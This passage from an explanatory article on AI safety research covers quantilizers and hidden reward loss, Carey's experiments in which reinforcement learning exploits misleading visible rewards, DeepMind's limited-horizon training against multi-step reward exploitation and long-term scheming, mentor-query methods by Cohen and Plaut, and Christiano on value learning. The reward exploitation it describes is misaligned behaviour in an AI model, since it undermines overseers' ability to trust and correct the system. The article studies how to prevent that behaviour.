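|---|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| The top 10% | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| The top 1% | 95 | 200 | −105 |

Selecting demonstrations with high visible reward improves the guarantee up to a point, but selecting too strictly ruins it. Stricter selection can increase the hidden loss because all of that loss might be concentrated in the demonstrations with the highest visible reward.

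The guarantee weakens if the hidden part can also be positive, because gains in ordinary demonstrations could conceal larger losses in the top ones. If hidden gains can reach 1, the guarantee for the top 10% falls from 60 to 51. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying all the demonstrations in their original proportions has any guarantee.

Carey also shows that if hidden losses are unlimited, an agent with any chance of taking an action that nobody demonstrated loses every guarantee. The random actions in MMDP and NRMM can be undemonstrated ones. Even with an added reward for resembling the expert, an agent that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and resemblance can still lose an unlimited amount if actions vary continuously.

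Carey's experiments used three simulated tasks with misleading visible rewards. In one, the agent had to drive a car out of a valley to a finish line as quickly as possible, but the visible reward favoured being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the visible reward favoured leaning forward. The third was a pinball game where the visible reward was the score, and the hidden part of the true reward penalised a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning earned a high visible reward and a low true reward in all three.

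The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. The best quantilizer on that task copied the top 1% of the demonstrations, about 38 out of 3,835. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game, so the experiments are weak evidence that it predicts where quantilizers will work well.

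The limit of 1/q also applies only to a single choice. An agent that picks from the top half of the actions at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence 2^20 (about a million) times as likely as a person would. If it instead picks one complete plan from the top half, it can at most double that sequence's probability. This helps explain Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games.

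A quantilizer gives up most of the benefit of finding unusual plans. If people would come up with a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs q to be about one in a million to pick it reliably, and its expected harm could then be a million times higher than theirs. It also has no base distribution where nobody has demonstrated anything. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

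*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also expresses scepticism about weaker optimisation, because it would restrict the system's planning everywhere, including where the reward is reliable, and the safety benefit is unlikely to justify the loss of performance. It also discusses a more selective restriction, in which training makes no updates based on outcomes beyond a limited time horizon. Training then gives the system no incentive to develop elaborate long-term schemes, and performance over shorter periods need not suffer. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, this kind of training, combined with approval feedback, prevented language-model agents from exploiting their reward over several steps.

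### Asking a mentor

An agent can also ask someone what to do when it doesn't know. Plaut and colleagues use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why some outside help is necessary. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither can't tell which is which. It can't safely try either one, but if it avoids one, it may miss the high reward. No exploration strategy solves this without further assumptions, but the agent can solve it by asking one question of a mentor who knows the answer.

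In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that decides when to ask the demonstrator for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one model predicts that the demonstrator goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, while another predicts 90% and 10%. The imitator goes left 60% of the time, goes right 10%, and asks the remaining 30%. As it learns more, the models' predictions become more similar and it asks less often.

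If the true model is in the set, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. Any extra probability comes from the times when it asks and the demonstrator chooses that action. If the imitator asks 10% of the time, an action is at most 1.1 times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge, and an action the demonstrator would never take has a probability of zero.

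In a toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. With about half a million possible models, the imitator asked for help around 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. Most steps involved no client, and the imitator asked for help in about 4% of the steps that required a recommendation.

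The formal guarantee is far weaker than this result. Cohen and colleagues bound the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking over an unlimited number of steps. If all models in the toy example start out equally likely, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Their bound on bad events is also very loose over many steps, because small increases in probability can multiply. For example, increasing by a factor of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a total factor of almost 14,000.

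The method also requires the imitator's possible models to include the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. The designer must choose how many of these models the imitator treats as plausible, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on this choice. However, the method works in any environment and needs no resets, so it could in principle apply to driving, where the agent can't start over after a crash.

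Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the assumptions that the agent has a model of the environment and observes rewards. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. This is much stricter than aiming for a high average, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has about a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps.

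They first prove that asking for help isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 separate groups, each with its own safe action, and a mentor's answer in one group doesn't help the agent in any other. The agent asks 100 questions and guesses in the remaining groups. If a wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 steps on average, the agent has about a 4 in a million chance of surviving a million steps, while the mentor would always survive.

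Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable under standard conditions. The second, called local generalization, is that knowledge transfers between similar situations. Specifically, using the mentor's action from a similar situation raises the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, the risk rises by at most 0.2 percentage points.

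The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the proposed action. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the share of steps at which it asks.

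How fast this happens depends heavily on the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed maximum rate of asking after a million steps is 10% with one feature, 53% with five and 93% with 50. The actual rate could be lower, but with many features an agent could meet the guarantee and still need almost constant supervision.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents whose actions affect later states and who must also earn reward. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier guarantees compare the two only in the states that the agent reaches, so an agent that has already entered Hell counts as successful, because no action there is better than another. Under the stricter comparison, the average loss per step and how often the agent asks for help both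 still go to zero, without any resets.

An agent of this kind is guaranteed only to learn to do about as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can eventually outperform a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes finitely many states and hypotheses about the environment. The mentor also has to be available before the agent acts and has to know what to do. At the blocked fork, one answer from the expert would settle which door to take. In a situation that is new to everyone, the mentor may have no better idea than the agent.

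### Working out what people want

A system that understood the demonstrator's values could act well in new situations without asking, and could do better than the demonstrator. Paul Christiano illustrates how hard this is with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. In it, a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations must find a reasonable description of what that person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open even with all this data, so neither more demonstrations nor more exploration would be enough to solve it.

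The difficulty is again separating people's goals from their mistakes. A more accurate model of a person predicts behaviour better, but a perfect model only reproduces the person, mistakes included. Existing methods usually treat mistakes as random noise, but human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. Christiano suspects that a principled search for what the brain optimises would most likely find something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

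Simple models of mistakes can work in narrow domains. Christiano thinks IRL can handle driving from one place to another, but probably not designing a city or running a company. One reader suggested to Christiano that when a person's preference is unclear, the system could try to maximise that person's agency. This might be a sensible default, but the system would have to learn what counts as agency, including in situations nobody has demonstrated.

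In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, published on the Arbital website, Christiano compares two kinds of value learning. An ambitious system learns what someone wants in the very long term and could keep pursuing it after that person dies. It would have to answer questions on which people are uncertain or inconsistent, such as how much weight to give the welfare of others. A narrow system learns the goals behind what someone is doing now, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It can correct mistakes that the person would recognise, but it doesn't replace their short-term goals with very different ones.

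The narrow approach rules out plans that depend on understanding someone's long-term values better than they do. Christiano argues that it can still achieve more than it seems. People have clear intermediate goals, such as gaining resources, learning more about what they want and staying in control of their AI systems. A system could pursue these with all its ability and leave decisions about long-term values to people. It could also help people think more carefully or carry out complicated plans one step at a time.

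Neither version has a formal guarantee like those for quantilizers or mentors. The narrow version also limits only what the system tries to infer, not how strongly it optimises for what it has inferred. A system that misunderstood what it means for people to stay in control could still exploit the mistake. Christiano accepts that the system would need a robust grasp of such concepts, but it wouldn't have to settle cases radically unlike its training all at once. It could keep collecting data and asking people questions as its interactions with them changed.
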